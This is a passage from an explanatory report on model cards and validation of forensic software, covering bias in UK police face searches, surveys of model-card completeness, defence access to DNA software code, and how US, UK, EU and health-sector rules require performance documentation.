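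The entry for picture quality is blank because every photograph in NPL's test was in focus. If a detective searches with a blurred still from a shop camera and gets no candidates, the "over 99 per cent" figure doesn't justify clearing everyone in the database. Until someone tests poor stills, "no candidates" should mean only that the search produced no lead.

The card has the least evidence on human review, which NPL did not test. If reviewers rejected 95 per cent of wrong candidates in every group, they would remove most of the harm, but a group with ten times as many false candidates would still have ten times as many people wrongly pursued. If reviewers found it harder to tell apart faces from some ethnic groups, review could widen the gap. No published figure shows which of these happens, so a reader can't assume that review corrects the errors or that it fails to.

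The expiry field would have been useful several times already. According to Wilding and Boffey, the database's search algorithm changed in 2021, and Home Office tests the next year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. If the new algorithm had required a new card, users would have seen those differences about three years before the December 2025 publication.

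A new version would also invalidate the card. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the vendor had reached version 5.9 while police were using 5.5. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. That may be true, but the claim would belong on a separate card for version 5.9, supported by a test of that version. The Idemia algorithm due to replace Cognitec's would also need its own card and test. The Home Office chose it partly by testing bidders' algorithms in its own test environment, and the card for the new service should include those results next to NPL's.

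A reasonable expiry entry for this software would be "one year after the test, on any change to the version or threshold, or when the database has grown by a tenth". The one-year limit follows CHAI's advice. The tenth is a judgement, and the police could replace it with a better figure after testing several database sizes. Under this rule, each threshold change in autumn 2024 would have required a new card, with a new entry for the reason.

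## Checking whether a card is complete, true and up to date

Someone who relies on a model card has to check that the developer filled in the parts that matter, that the figures are right, and that they still describe the tool in use. The first check requires only the card, so researchers have done it on a large scale.

### What developers leave blank

Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models, displays each model's description under the label "model card". Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43 per cent) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used software that searched for keywords to find out which sections each developer had written. The table gives percentages of cards:

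| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Most developers described how they had built the model but not how well it worked. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9 per cent of evaluation sections, or about 4 per cent of all cards. These figures tended to cover the whole test set instead of separate groups. Their method sorted sentences by topic, so it may have missed results that appeared only in tables.

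Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. Automatic entry would also suit several fields on a forensic card, because software can record its own version, threshold and database size more reliably than a busy analyst can. However, it can't fill in results for a group that nobody tested.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand and asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each. They were 102 model cards from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub, and 30 ordinary GitHub documents for comparison. Fewer than half of the documents covered 18 of the 22 topics. Across all the documents, 32 per cent named uses to avoid, 35 per cent mentioned bias or ethics, and under 10 per cent included any measurement of it. On average,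 the Hugging Face cards were no more informative than the GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards.

One of the better cards was Nvidia's for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images. According to the card, PeopleNet performs worse on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20 per cent hidden, and in dark scenes. A police force could turn limits like these directly into a rule for rejecting images.

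Later surveys found fuller cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 per cent of 100 Hugging Face cards. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 15 per cent from three years earlier, because the sample was much smaller and the researchers judged the content differently. About 60 per cent of the cards covered bias and fairness, often superficially. The information was also hard to find, because the cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for how to use the model.

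Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models vote on whether the public documentation for 50 models covered each item in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The exercise cost less than $3. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, and most providers scored below 60. A police force could screen vendors' cards cheaply in this way, but it would have to choose its own weights, because this scheme gives fairness and bias tests 3 points out of 100. A developer could omit those tests and still score 97, and the omission would matter far more on a card for face-search software.

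A model's popularity is a poor guide to the quality of its card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face whose trained parameters are public. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 included safety-related information, but many developers wrote only a general warning such as "may generate harmful content", with no test that a reader could repeat. The number of downloads barely predicted how thorough the documentation was, and the developer's identity was a better predictor. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards among the top 100 models, but they compared those models with the whole site. A buyer should look at a vendor's earlier cards instead of assuming that a widely used product has a good one.

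Even a published score is hard to check if the developer leaves out the test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on standard tests, known as benchmarks. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. In those, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

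For 98.2 per cent of combinations, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of results differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold. Differences in settings could explain many of these gaps, even if every reported figure was accurate. For a forensic tool, the corresponding settings include the decision threshold, the database size and the number of contributors the analyst assumed for a DNA mixture.

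### Two experiments with better cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card makes a model more popular. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards with downloads of 92 similar models that received no new card.

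The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. For the 16 models in the later batch, downloads rose by 29.0 per cent (95 per cent interval 10.6 to 47.5), with no significant change in the comparison group. For the 26 models in the earlier batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is unconvincing because the holiday fell within both follow-up periods and affected the comparison models too. The evidence that cards increase downloads is therefore weak, and more downloads wouldn't show that people had chosen better models.

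Bhat and colleagues tried to improve model cards by nudging developers as they worked. Their program, DocML, displays the sections of a model card beside the developer's code. It explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples and warns developers when they export a card with an empty section. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe.

Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part, eight with DocML and eight without. Each received some code and a poor model card for it. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the documentation, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

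Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. This result is only suggestive, because if three of the sixteen would have written about ethics anyway, there was a 10 per cent chance that all three would have been in the DocML group. Everyone had also just heard about model cards, which may have made the program's reminders less noticeable. Bhat and colleagues accept that a laboratory study is a poor way to measure nudging.

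DocML did not help people correct mismatches between the card and the code. The researchers had planted three without telling the participants. The DocML group fixed nine of 24, and the other group fixed ten. Together, the two groups corrected only 40 per cent of the mismatches, even though they had the code to check the card against, which the reader of a forensic card usually does not.

### When a complete card is misleading

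A reader can use arithmetic to catch some errors. Suppose a card describes a test with 1,000 items, of which 100 are true cases, and gives a sensitivity of 90 per cent, a false positive rate of 4 per cent and a PPV of 90 per cent. The first two rates imply 90 true positives and 36 false positives, so the PPV should be 71 per cent. The developer has either miscalculated or taken the figures from different tests.

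When a group is small, readers can also check whether a percentage corresponds to a whole number of people. If a card states that 7.5 per cent of 60 people had a false match, that would be four and a half people. The figure could still be right if the developer calculated an error rate for each person and averaged the rates, as NPL did for its volunteers, but the card should explain that.

Checking the arithmetic won't show that the developer picked an easy test set or a threshold that makes the results look better. The choice of groups can also hide a large difference in error rates. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that the best system available in March 2025 had a false positive rate among older women from West Africa (over 65) that was 358 times its rate among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and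 50. A developer who reported results separately by age, sex and region could publish three accurate tables without showing a gap of that size.

The reader therefore needs evidence beyond what the developer chose to report. An external validation supplies some if the tester controls the data and is free to publish a bad result. A dated test plan also helps, because a reader can compare the planned groups and thresholds with those on the card. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a plan registered in advance for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection. If there is no such plan, the reader should ask for a list of every test the developer ran on that version, including those missing from the card.

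### Letting the defence test the software

An independent tester may still have no reason to examine the conditions of one particular case. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that defendants should be able to do this themselves. The defence would choose conditions relevant to the case and look for those where the tool performs worst, instead of relying on its average performance.

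Suppose a DNA program wrongly links non-contributors to a sample in 1 per cent of tests overall, and a case involves degraded DNA from four people, two of them brothers. The defence could make similar mixtures, vary the amount of DNA and the brothers' shares, and find that the error rate reaches 12 per cent when one brother's share is very small. The prosecution could reply that this mixture differs from the one in the case. Both sides would then be arguing about how the program performs on mixtures like the one in the case, which is more relevant than its overall error rate.

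Anyone who searches many conditions for a bad result will eventually find one by chance, so the defence should repeat the worst condition with fresh samples before relying on the figure. Resources are a harder problem, since a defendant needs a working copy of the software, suitable test samples and an expert who can use both. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that institutional barriers like these could prevent such tests even where the method is sound.

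Sometimes the defence also wants the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. A New Jersey appeal court ruled on such a request in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. Prosecutors had used TrueAllele, a DNA mixture program from Cybergenetics, to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting. The company argued that its code was a trade secret that competitors could exploit, that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable, and that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. It offered a supervised inspection under strict conditions, and the trial judge refused to order fuller access.

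The appeal court overturned that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a specific need for the code is entitled to see it, along with records of testing, bugs and changes, under a confidentiality order. Such an order answers most of the trade-secret argument, because the defence's expert can examine the code without a competitor seeing it. But courts have disagreed about access. In 2015 a California appeal court refused access to the same program's code because the defendant had not shown that he needed it to challenge the results.

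Cybergenetics was right that nobody can learn a program's error rate by reading its code. An expert has to run the program to measure that, because flawless code can still implement a poor model of how DNA degrades. But a code review can find faults that a set of test samples misses, and may be needed to explain why the program goes wrong. When a federal judge gave the defence access to New York City's own DNA program in 2016, the defence's expert found that it discarded some of the data, a step that the published description of the method did not mention.

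### Comparing an old version with a new one

A card can be accurate when someone signs it and wrong a month later, which is why it matters that the New Jersey court included change records. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model.

The Police National Database had the opposite problem. Police were still using version 5.5 of the search software after Cognitec had reached 5.9, so NPL's results described the version in service, but police were missing any improvements in the newer one. Upgrading may fix faults found in the old version, but police would then be using software whose performance nobody has measured independently.

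A police force can resolve this by running both versions on the same images before it switches. It should keep these images from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the new version to them. Here are invented results for 1,000 searches for people who are in the database:

| | New version finds the person | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the person | 950 | 20 |
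| Old version misses the person | 25 | 5 |

The new version finds 975 people and the old one 970. It finds 25 people the old one missed, but misses 20 the old one found. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven among the 45 changed results would occur more than half the time, so this test gives no good reason to think the upgrade is better. The 20 new misses are worth examining because, if 15 of them were searches for Black men, the upgrade could make the software worse for that group while slightly improving the overall figure.

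The force also needs non-mated searches and a new threshold sweep. It can run the old and new versions side by side on real searches for a few weeks, without acting on the new version's results.

### What the police inspectors found

After NPL's test exposed the bias, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use retrospective face searches. The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate found that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match.

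Some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny. NPL's results, which came from sharp photographs, don't apply to those searches. The software could reject pictures with more than one face or ask the user to mark one. Blur is harder to handle until someone tests how much of it the software can tolerate.

The inspectors also found investigators who did not know that a search result was intelligence, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on results and took inappropriate action. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the NPCC, replied that the police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately. But the findings weaken the Home Office's argument that human review protects the public from the software's bias, because an officer who misunderstands a result can't review it properly.

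Police did not always record their searches, so nobody can calculate an error rate from "a small number of cases". The missing records also affect the earlier finding that forces had recorded no wrongful arrests. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, accepted in December 2025 that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". With incomplete records, it is hard to tell whether there was no harm or nobody noticed it.

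The ICO has also been auditing police use of the technology. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that its audits of five forces found inconsistent compliance with data protection rules, with weaker results for retrospective searches than for live ones. These audits do not measure accuracy. An auditor can confirm that a person checks every match without finding out how often that person is wrong. In Police Professional's *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT*, the regulator explained that its audit of South Wales and Gwent Police covered matters such as staff training and how long the forces kept personal information, and was not a detailed assessment of the technology.

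### Measuring the tool together with its users

Neither NPL's test nor the audits and the inspection measured the share of leads reaching an investigation that point to the wrong person.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the person sought is in the database in 300 of them. The software lists the right person in 95 per cent of those 300 searches, and lists only strangers in 40 per cent of the other 700. The table compares two invented reviewers using the same software at the same threshold:

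| | Careful reviewer | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the right person when listed, per cent | 85 | 95 |
| Accepts a stranger when only strangers are listed, per cent | 10 | 50 |
| Correct leads | 242 | 271 |
| Wrong leads | 28 | 140 |
| Share of leads that are wrong, per cent | 10 | 34 |

The trusting reviewer forwards 29 more correct leads and 112 more wrong ones than the other reviewer. The calculation leaves out searches where the right person is on the list but the reviewer picks somebody else, so the real share of wrong leads would be higher for both reviewers. Testing the software alone could not detect the difference between the two reviewers.

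Police could measure the rate of wrong leads by adding test searches to the normal workload, using photographs of volunteers, some of whom have agreed to have a picture in the database. Face searches are digital, so reviewers need not know which ones are tests. If 150 test searches for people who aren't in the database produced ten wrong leads, the rate would be 6.7 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12 per cent. That is too imprecise for comparing ethnic groups, but precise enough to show if reviewers as a group were accepting half of the wrong candidates they see. The supervisor would have to stop each test before an investigator acted on it.

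### What to log and when to test again

Routine records can't replace planted tests, because police usually learn the truth only about the results they follow up. For example, POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6, so fewer than 0.5 per cent were wrong. But the record doesn't include wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, so it can't be used to calculate a false negative rate. The force now uses a threshold of 0.64, so the 2024–25 figure should be reported with the 0.6 threshold.

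For a retrospective search, the police should log enough detail for someone else to reconstruct what happened:

| What to log for each search | What it can reveal | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and database size | A change in the tool or its settings | After any new version or threshold, or substantial growth in the database |
| Source of the picture, pixels between the eyes, number of faces and any editing | Pictures unlike those in the test | When a noticeable share fall outside the tested range |
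| Number of candidates and highest score | A shift in the software's output | When the share of searches with candidates leaves its usual range |
| Each reviewer's decision, recorded separately | Reviewers who accept too much or disagree often | When planted tests give a rate outside the card's bound |
| Further evidence, the outcome and how police established it | Wrong leads | When wrong leads become more common, in total or for one group |

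Even a single wrongful arrest should prompt an immediate review of the search that led to it. Police also need to follow up a random sample of searches, not only those that led to a charge. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share of wrong leads to within about 5 percentage points. Comparing groups requires some records of ethnicity, sex and age, so the police should decide in advance who may see those records and how long to keep them.

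The usual range in the third row depends on the number of searches. If 56 per cent of searches normally return candidates, chance alone would rarely move the monthly figure by more than about 1 percentage point with 24,000 searches a month, or about 7 points for a force that runs 500.

By that standard, the inspectorate's figure of 74 per cent should have prompted questions. According to police documents, the share was 56 per cent in 2024, before the threshold briefly went up. The inspectorate may have counted searches differently or included other databases. If not, the rise is far too large to be chance. Better pictures could have caused it, which would be good news, but so could a lower threshold or a larger database. Logging the threshold, database size and picture quality for each search would let the police distinguish these explanations.

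## What courts and regulators require

A US rule on hospital software comes closest to legally requiring a model card, but the federal government has proposed removing it. Other courts and regulators ask for some of the same information under different names. They differ in what they want written down, who may read it, and whether they want separate results for different groups.

### Rule 702 and the rate of error

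In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinions. The side that calls the expert, known as the *proponent*, must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- (b) the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

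Parts (c) and (d) roughly match PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied.

The rule doesn't define "reliable". In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said judges could consider whether scientists can test the method and have done so, whether it has been through peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The Court called the inquiry flexible, so a judge can still admit a method that does badly on one factor. Many state courts use a similar test, while others rely mainly on general acceptance.

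The Court made error rate a factor but set no maximum and did not specify which error rate it meant. For the cartridge cases in Baldwin and colleagues' study, a prosecutor could cite a false positive rate of 1.0 per cent and a defence lawyer 34.8 per cent, depending on how they treated inconclusive answers. Rule 702 does not require results by group or condition either, but the other side can use part (d) to ask for them, because an overall error rate is little evidence of whether a voice comparison worked on five seconds of noisy speech.

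Rule 702 prescribes no standard document either. The expert's disclosures go to the opposing side before trial, and the public sees them only if they enter the court record and the judge doesn't seal them. The rule also covers only what a party offers as evidence. If police use a face search to find a suspect and then build the case on other evidence, the prosecution may never mention the search in court, and no judge will look at its error rate. A rule like this would therefore not cover most uses of a tool like the Police National Database's face search.

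### The proposal for machine-generated evidence

Even when the output reaches the courtroom, Rule 702 may not apply. If a police officer runs a face search and tells the jury what the computer returned, the officer is only reporting an expert opinion that the software produced, not giving one. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, describes a nearly identical case, in which the witness pressed the button and "has no idea how the system works".

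In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended a new Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments." The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

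The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the new rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. They do when an expert testifies, as the committee agrees, but they don't help when the witness is the police officer who ran the program. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), thinks the American rules are mostly adequate but also sees this gap, since no rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. His article proposes a solution based on hearsay law. The committee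 had doubted that hearsay law would apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

The Justice Department and the public defenders disagreed about whether anyone offers AI evidence this way. Elizabeth Shapiro, speaking for the department, told the committee in May 2026 that the problem had not yet arisen in court. She said judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The department also worried that Rule 707 would cover familiar tools that combine AI with other technology, and it would prefer not to have the rule at all.

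Nicole Owens, a federal defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between an exact copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships. Prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to challenge it, so both offices have an interest in the answer. But Owens could point to examples in the committee's papers, and a few real cases are enough to refute the claim that the problem is only anticipated, though not to establish how common it is.

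Owens's distinction also helps show when a court needs a model card. An examiner can confirm that a copy of a phone is complete by comparing it with the original, but a program's conclusion that two people are close associates has an error rate that somebody has to measure.

Other opponents feared the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supported the aim but argued that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Several comments raised a related worry, that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would let parties avoid calling one. The American College of Trial Lawyers, however, endorsed the proposal because AI outputs often work like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

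### The revised draft

The committee rewrote the rule in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires the proponent to give the other side reasonable notice. The rule ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that indicate a low error rate.

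The explanatory note attached to the draft is more useful to an evaluator than the rule itself. It expects a judge to consider, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system and can get access to it, for example through research licences;
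- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why the process works.

A model card with results by condition would answer the second question directly. A judge would learn more by asking for the error rate on Black women's faces than by asking the first question, because a tool trained on plenty of those faces can still make more errors on them. The note also covers systems that nobody can explain, including most modern face-recognition software. Test results would matter more than an explanation for these tools, because the judge should usually exclude their output unless an expert shows how the system was trained and proves, for instance with validation studies, that it makes few errors.

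The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance Rule 707. The changes to the rule were large enough to need another round of public comment, and members first wanted advice from technical experts and trial lawyers. In June the committee's parent body, the Standing Committee, received the rule only as an information item (Judicial Conference, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version would need more than three years to take effect.

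The committee scheduled a conference on the draft for 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the conference's purpose as deciding whether the AI rules were necessary and, if so, how to write them. As far as public sources show, the committee has not announced what it concluded. An undated Law360 article, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, though it may predate the conference. Whatever the outcome, lawyers can already put the questions in the draft note to an expert under Rule 702.

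The same conference was due to discuss a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party that called a recording fake would first need evidence that could lead a reasonable person to conclude that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts normally apply. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. The survey also brought to light a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that AI produced them. A lawyer who relies on a deepfake detector under such a rule should expect questions about how it performs on material like the recording in dispute.

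### British law and British plans

The UK has no statute specifically about police face searches. Police rely on their general powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law. The most relevant ruling on testing is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned a force's use of live face-recognition cameras. The vendor had kept details of its training data secret, and the force had not checked, either itself or through an independent party, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that this failure to check breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups.

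Police must therefore make reasonable efforts to find out about bias. But the duty doesn't set an acceptable error rate or require a force to publish its results or its threshold. Because publication wasn't required, the findings about the Police National Database could stay unpublished for more than a year.

Evidence in court is subject to somewhat firmer rules. In England and Wales, a judge deciding whether expert evidence is reliable may consider whether the expert has properly accounted for a test's margin of uncertainty. A statutory code from the Forensic Science Regulator, in force since October 2023, also requires laboratories to validate their methods for the activities it covers. As in the US, neither rule does much to regulate a search that only produces a lead.

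On 4 November 2026 the government set out its plans for a new law in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The consultation behind it had opened on 4 December 2025, the day the Home Office published NPL's findings. In the table, the right-hand column is a statement of intent:

| | Law now | Announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
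| Basis for police use | General police powers, limited by other laws | A dedicated legal framework with specific powers and obligations |
| Bias | Police must make reasonable efforts to check | Independent testing for bias by age, gender or race |
| Oversight | Several bodies, including the ICO | One independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards |
| Detailed rules | Guidance and each force's own policies | A legal code |

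The government wrote that it "intends to introduce" the framework, so none of the requirements in the right-hand column binds a police force until Parliament passes it. The promised independent testing could also repeat the weaknesses of the tests already published. A test that reported results separately by age, gender and race would have revealed the large gap that NPL found between Black and white people at a threshold of 0.80, but not that Black women had far more false positives than Black men. If the law required results for combined groups, such as Black women, at the threshold and database size in use, it would be much harder to satisfy with a test that made the system look better than it is.

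### The EU's AI Act

The EU has the most detailed requirements, but they are not yet in force. The AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include software that identifies people remotely from their faces, and tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence or estimate the risk of reoffending. It is less clear whether the high-risk category covers DNA mixture programs, because they measure the strength of evidence rather than its reliability.

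The developer, which the Act calls the *provider*, has to prepare two kinds of document. The first is a technical file (Article 11 and Annex IV), which must be complete before the system goes on the market. It covers the version, the intended purpose, the training and test data, the testing procedures and the measures of accuracy, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used. Under the Act, national authorities can demand the file, but the public and defendants can't.

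The second document is the instructions for use (Article 13), which go to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. They must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it, and the arrangements for human oversight. The provider has to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so a police force could receive less information about unequal error rates than the regulator has on file. The EU's public register of high-risk systems won't supply the missing information, because police systems are listed in a section closed to the public.

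Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. The provider must declare the level and the measure used. Article 9 is closer to good testing practice because it requires the provider to test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Most model cards lack such thresholds, but Article 9 lets the provider choose them and doesn't require the provider to show them to the deployer.

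The Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote face identification before the deployer acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for the police. The requirement does not include measuring how often the two people are wrong.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for the listed high-risk uses, which include biometrics and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August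 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the EU delayed the rules to make sure that the technical standards and other support were ready first.

The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and widens the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The wider legal basis should help evaluators, who can't report error rates by ethnicity without recording people's ethnicity.

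The Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (see the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This could help buyers outside the EU. A British police force has no rights under the Act, but if its vendor sells the same version to police in the EU, the vendor will have to write the technical file anyway, and the force could require a copy in its contract.

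### The US health rule

American hospitals already have a right to much of this information. A federal rule, HTI-1, finalised in late 2023, covers *predictive decision support*, meaning software that uses patterns in data to predict something about a patient, such as the risk of sepsis. It applies to companies that supply such tools with their federally certified patient-record systems. The rule is separate from the FDA's regulation of medical devices, under which the example card is optional.

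The company must disclose 31 *source attributes* for each tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). They cover the developer and funding, the output, intended and out-of-scope uses, training and test data, external validation, performance and plans for updates. Companies had until the end of 2024 to comply. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software, either displayed directly or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The readers are therefore clinicians and other hospital staff, not patients or the public.

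The rule calls for measures of validity and fairness in both the developer's own test data and external data. The developer chooses the groups and measures, so the rule doesn't guarantee results for combined groups. If nobody has validated the tool externally, the company can state that the information is unavailable. This is better than a blank because a hospital then knows that it would be the first to test the tool on outside patients.

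ONC, the office that runs the certification scheme, now wants to drop these requirements. Its proposal, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" what ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls the AI "model card" requirements. ONC generally aims to reduce costs for developers and hospitals. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that, for the model cards, ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

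Critics object that the government would weaken oversight just as hospitals adopt more AI. A contributor to The Regulatory Review notes that HTI-1 was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. The California Attorney General's Office wrote to ONC in February 2026 to defend the cards as a source of basic information about a tool.

ONC is right that nobody has shown that the cards improve patients' care. But when it proposed abolishing them, companies had been required to provide them for only about a year, which was too short a time to find out. A doctor on a busy ward probably won't read 31 entries, so the better test is whether the cards help the committees that choose software. When hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, for example, a committee that knew how Epic had defined the onset of sepsis could have seen that the reported accuracy didn't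 measure what it needed to know. ONC could have checked whether committees use the cards this way before making its proposal.

HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026, so the disclosure duty remained in force. If ONC adopts the proposal unchanged, the duty will end when the final rule takes effect, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. Hospitals would then depend on contracts and on voluntary formats such as CHAI's.

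### How the rules compare with the card

The table compares these requirements with the fields of the adapted card. "Draft" marks questions that appear only in the note to the revised Rule 707, and the UK column covers current law on police face searches:

| Field | US federal courts | UK police | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | US health rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | Judge and parties | Mainly the force and regulators | Authorities; users get a shorter version | Hospital staff |
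| Claim with a bound set in advance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Version | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Uses and prohibited uses | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Factors tested | Draft | No | Partly | Partly |
| Relevant factors not tested | No | No | No | No |
| Test data | Draft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error rates | A factor to consider | No | Yes | Yes |
| Results by group | No | Must check for bias | Yes, but not always for users | Yes, groups not specified |
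| Confidence intervals | No | No | No | No |
| Threshold in use | No | No | No | No |
| Human role | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy of tool and reviewer together | No | No | No | No |
| Who ran the test | Draft | No | Partly | Yes |
| Expiry date | No | No | No | No |

The threshold and the accuracy of human review, the two most serious blanks on the Police National Database card, are both in rows that contain only "no". One reason is that the EU and the US health rule make the developer mainly responsible for documenting performance, while the organisation using the tool chooses the threshold and employs the reviewers. The EU also requires deployers to assign trained people to oversee the system and to keep its logs, among other duties, but not to report an error rate for the whole process. A legislator could close much of this gap by requiring public bodies to publish the threshold they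 use, their reason for choosing it, and the results of a test that includes their own staff.
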